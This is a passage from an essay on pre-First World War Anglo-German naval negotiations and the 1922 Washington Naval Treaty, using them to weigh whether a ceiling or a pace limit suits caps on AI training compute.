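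British ministers then began to fear that Germany might build even faster than it announced. They expected it to have 13 dreadnoughts, the newest type of battleship, by February 1912 if it built at the normal pace, but Woodward explains that German factories and shipyards could have sped up suddenly. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* describes reports that materials were already being assembled in November 1908 for ships due to be started in April 1909. Britain proposed that each country let the other's naval attaché see its ships under construction, but Germany refused.

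Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who became German chancellor in July 1909, offered to slow the pace of construction. As the British understood the offer, Germany would still complete the same number of ships by 1918 but would build fewer in the early years and more in the later ones. Germany never gave a yearly schedule.

Suppose Germany planned to complete 24 ships from 1911 to 1918, three a year. Under a slowdown of the kind it offered, it might complete two a year for four years and then four a year, which would still total 24 by 1918. The last column shows a lasting limit of two a year, which is closer to a growth cap.

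| End of year | Ships under the original plan | Ships with a temporary slowdown | Ships under a lasting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 1914 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 1916 | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| 1918 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| 1922 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

A fleet of N ships takes N/n years to build at n ships a year. The lasting limit therefore delays the full fleet by 24/2 − 24/3 = 4 years but does not make it smaller. The temporary slowdown does not delay the full fleet. Germany falls at most four ships behind its original plan, at the end of 1914, and catches up by 1918.

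Britain would have saved little money. If it wanted 16 ships for every ten German ones, a ratio discussed at the time, it could have put off about six ships by the end of 1914. From 1915 it would have had to build 6.4 ships a year instead of 4.8. A compute cap that let developers make up lost growth would have the same flaw. Four years of growth at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year followed by four at 0.6 reach the same level as eight years at 0.4, but the fastest growth comes when the models are largest.

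Even a temporary slowdown can help a country that can use the time. But in return Germany wanted Britain to promise to stay neutral if a third country attacked Germany. According to Cook, British ministers thought this dangerous because Austria could formally start a war with Russia, alliances would bring in Germany and France, and Britain would have to watch Germany defeat France. The promise might also have prevented Britain from defending Belgium, which a treaty required it to do. Britain declined in the autumn of 1909.

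The next year Britain stopped insisting that Germany reduce its programme. It offered to discuss either a slower pace of building or an agreement in which Germany would not enlarge the programme and both sides would exchange information about construction. The German Emperor told the British ambassador that he would never agree not to enlarge it. In May 1911 Germany also withdrew its offer to build more slowly, saying that its shipyards needed steady orders. Two months later it sent a warship to Agadir in Morocco, and the crisis that followed interrupted the talks.

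### The Haldane mission

Lord Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin in February 1912 to explore an agreement. Two days before he arrived, the Emperor announced a further expansion of the army and navy, including three more capital ships. Haldane asked what use a declaration of friendship would be if both countries then had to build more ships against each other.

The German government would not reduce the new programme, but it again offered to slow construction temporarily in return for a political agreement. This time the slowdown would be only an unwritten understanding and would apply to a larger planned fleet. In the example above, Germany would have ended with 27 ships instead of 24.

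In March the British cabinet offered to declare that Britain would neither make nor join an unprovoked attack on Germany. The German ambassador asked the cabinet to add a promise of "at least a benevolent neutrality" if war were forced on Germany, according to The Spectator's *The Pre-War Armaments* (1930), a review of diplomatic documents from both countries. Prime Minister Herbert Asquith wrote in April that Britain could not promise neutrality and that Germany had made "no firm or solid offer, even in exchange for that". The talks soon collapsed.

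Each side feared that the other would accept its concessions and then change policy. The British thought that Germany might one day try to crush France while Britain was bound to stay out. The Germans replied in a memorandum that Britain might turn hostile after Germany had given up the security of its naval programme. A slowdown in building is a poor trade for a promise of neutrality, because a country can speed up again within months, but the outcome of a war decided in the meantime is hard to reverse.

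In 1912 and 1913, Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy, proposed a "naval holiday," promising that Britain would build no ships in any year that Germany built none. This would have delayed both fleets without any bargain over neutrality, but Germany did not take it up. A shared pause would have preserved Britain's lead, so Germany had less to gain from it. Churchill also planned to outbuild any German increase to convince German leaders that they could not catch up, according to the International Churchill Society (2015).

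### Why the Anglo-German talks failed

Cook blames Germany, which he thinks mainly wanted to separate Britain from France and Russia. He was writing for a British public at war with Germany, so his judgement needs support from elsewhere. The Spectator's reviewer, who had documents from both governments, reached much the same conclusion in 1930 and added that German statesmen could not control admirals who had the Emperor's support. But the reviewer was also British and was writing with hindsight.

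Maurer (1997), in *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I*, puts more weight on incompatible aims. British leaders wanted to remove the threat from the German navy, while Germany wanted a powerful battle fleet, so no building schedule could satisfy both. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau, quoted in *Anglo-German Relations Prior to the Great War*, claimed more broadly that disarmament has no chance until the countries have settled their political disputes. Germany's demand for a political agreement first is consistent with this, but Britain could not accept the agreement Germany wanted.

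Difficulty of inspection is a weaker explanation. Bethmann Hollweg told the German parliament in 1911 that no country would weaken its defences unless it was certain its neighbour was not secretly exceeding the limit. But Keefer (2011), in *Great Britain and naval arms control*, points out that warships took a long time to build and were easy to check, and that visits by naval attachés were already a normal part of diplomacy. Britain still worried during the scare of 1909 that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding, but Germany could have eased that worry by accepting the visits.

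Rivals in AI would have a harder time, since a hidden training run may leave much less time to respond than a hidden battleship. Better inspection would help, but it probably would not have saved the Anglo-German talks, because the two governments disagreed about what the limit should achieve.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the war, the leading naval powers agreed on ceilings. The treaty they signed in Washington in February 1922 limited total capital ship tonnage to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, according to EBSCO. No single capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

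The American plan behind the treaty was to stop building capital ships at once and scrap more than half the existing and planned tonnage of the three largest navies. Britain and Japan welcomed a pause in building but resisted the proposed ratio of five American and five British tons to three Japanese, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The parties agreed more easily on restraint than on shares, as with mackerel and oil.

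Japan accepted the lower share partly because the treaty also limited the much richer United States. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that an agreement would make the American fleet less of a threat, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Without a treaty, Japan might have fallen further behind.

The treaty's limits held for almost 15 years. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

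Construction meanwhile moved to other ships. The treaty did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers and submarines a country could have, as Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons, and navies then designed cruisers to reach that size. The first two American classes built under the treaty were just under the limit, and an essay from StMU Research Scholars concludes that "the ceiling had become the floor". In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit the smaller types as well.

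Under a cap on the size of each training run, developers might likewise train every important model at the maximum size and use their remaining chips for uncapped work.

Historians disagree about how much the treaty itself achieved. Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that the treaty matched what the American, British and Japanese governments already wanted. Britain, for example, had told its armed forces in 1919 to budget as if there would be no great war for ten years. On this view, the treaty lasted while governments wanted to save money and ended when Japan wanted to expand. But governments that want to save money may still need a treaty to assure them that their rivals will do the same.

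The naval historian John Jordan takes a more favourable view of the treaty. *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025), a Libertarian Institute review of his work, argues that the treaty met its own limited aims and served all five countries fairly well, and that people call it a failure because the Second World War followed.

### Whether a ceiling is easier to agree than a pace

These cases are too few and differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the type of limit, so they don't show that rivals can agree on a ceiling but not on a pace. The Washington powers had just come through an exhausting war, and they settled political disputes in the Pacific at the same conference. Pre-war Britain and Germany had no such settlement, and Germany attached a demand for neutrality that would have been just as unacceptable with a fixed ceiling. The Hague proposal involved many more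 countries and had little support from the start.

A much older ceiling also shows how hard it is to judge whether a limit worked. In 1817 Britain and the United States agreed to keep only a few small armed vessels on the Great Lakes. Wehberg reports that many writers praised the results, but that the French writer René Waultrin counted ten American vessels there in 1909, well above the agreed number. The two countries were by then on good terms, so the extra ships caused little alarm. They might have stayed at peace without the limit, or it might have helped them become friends.
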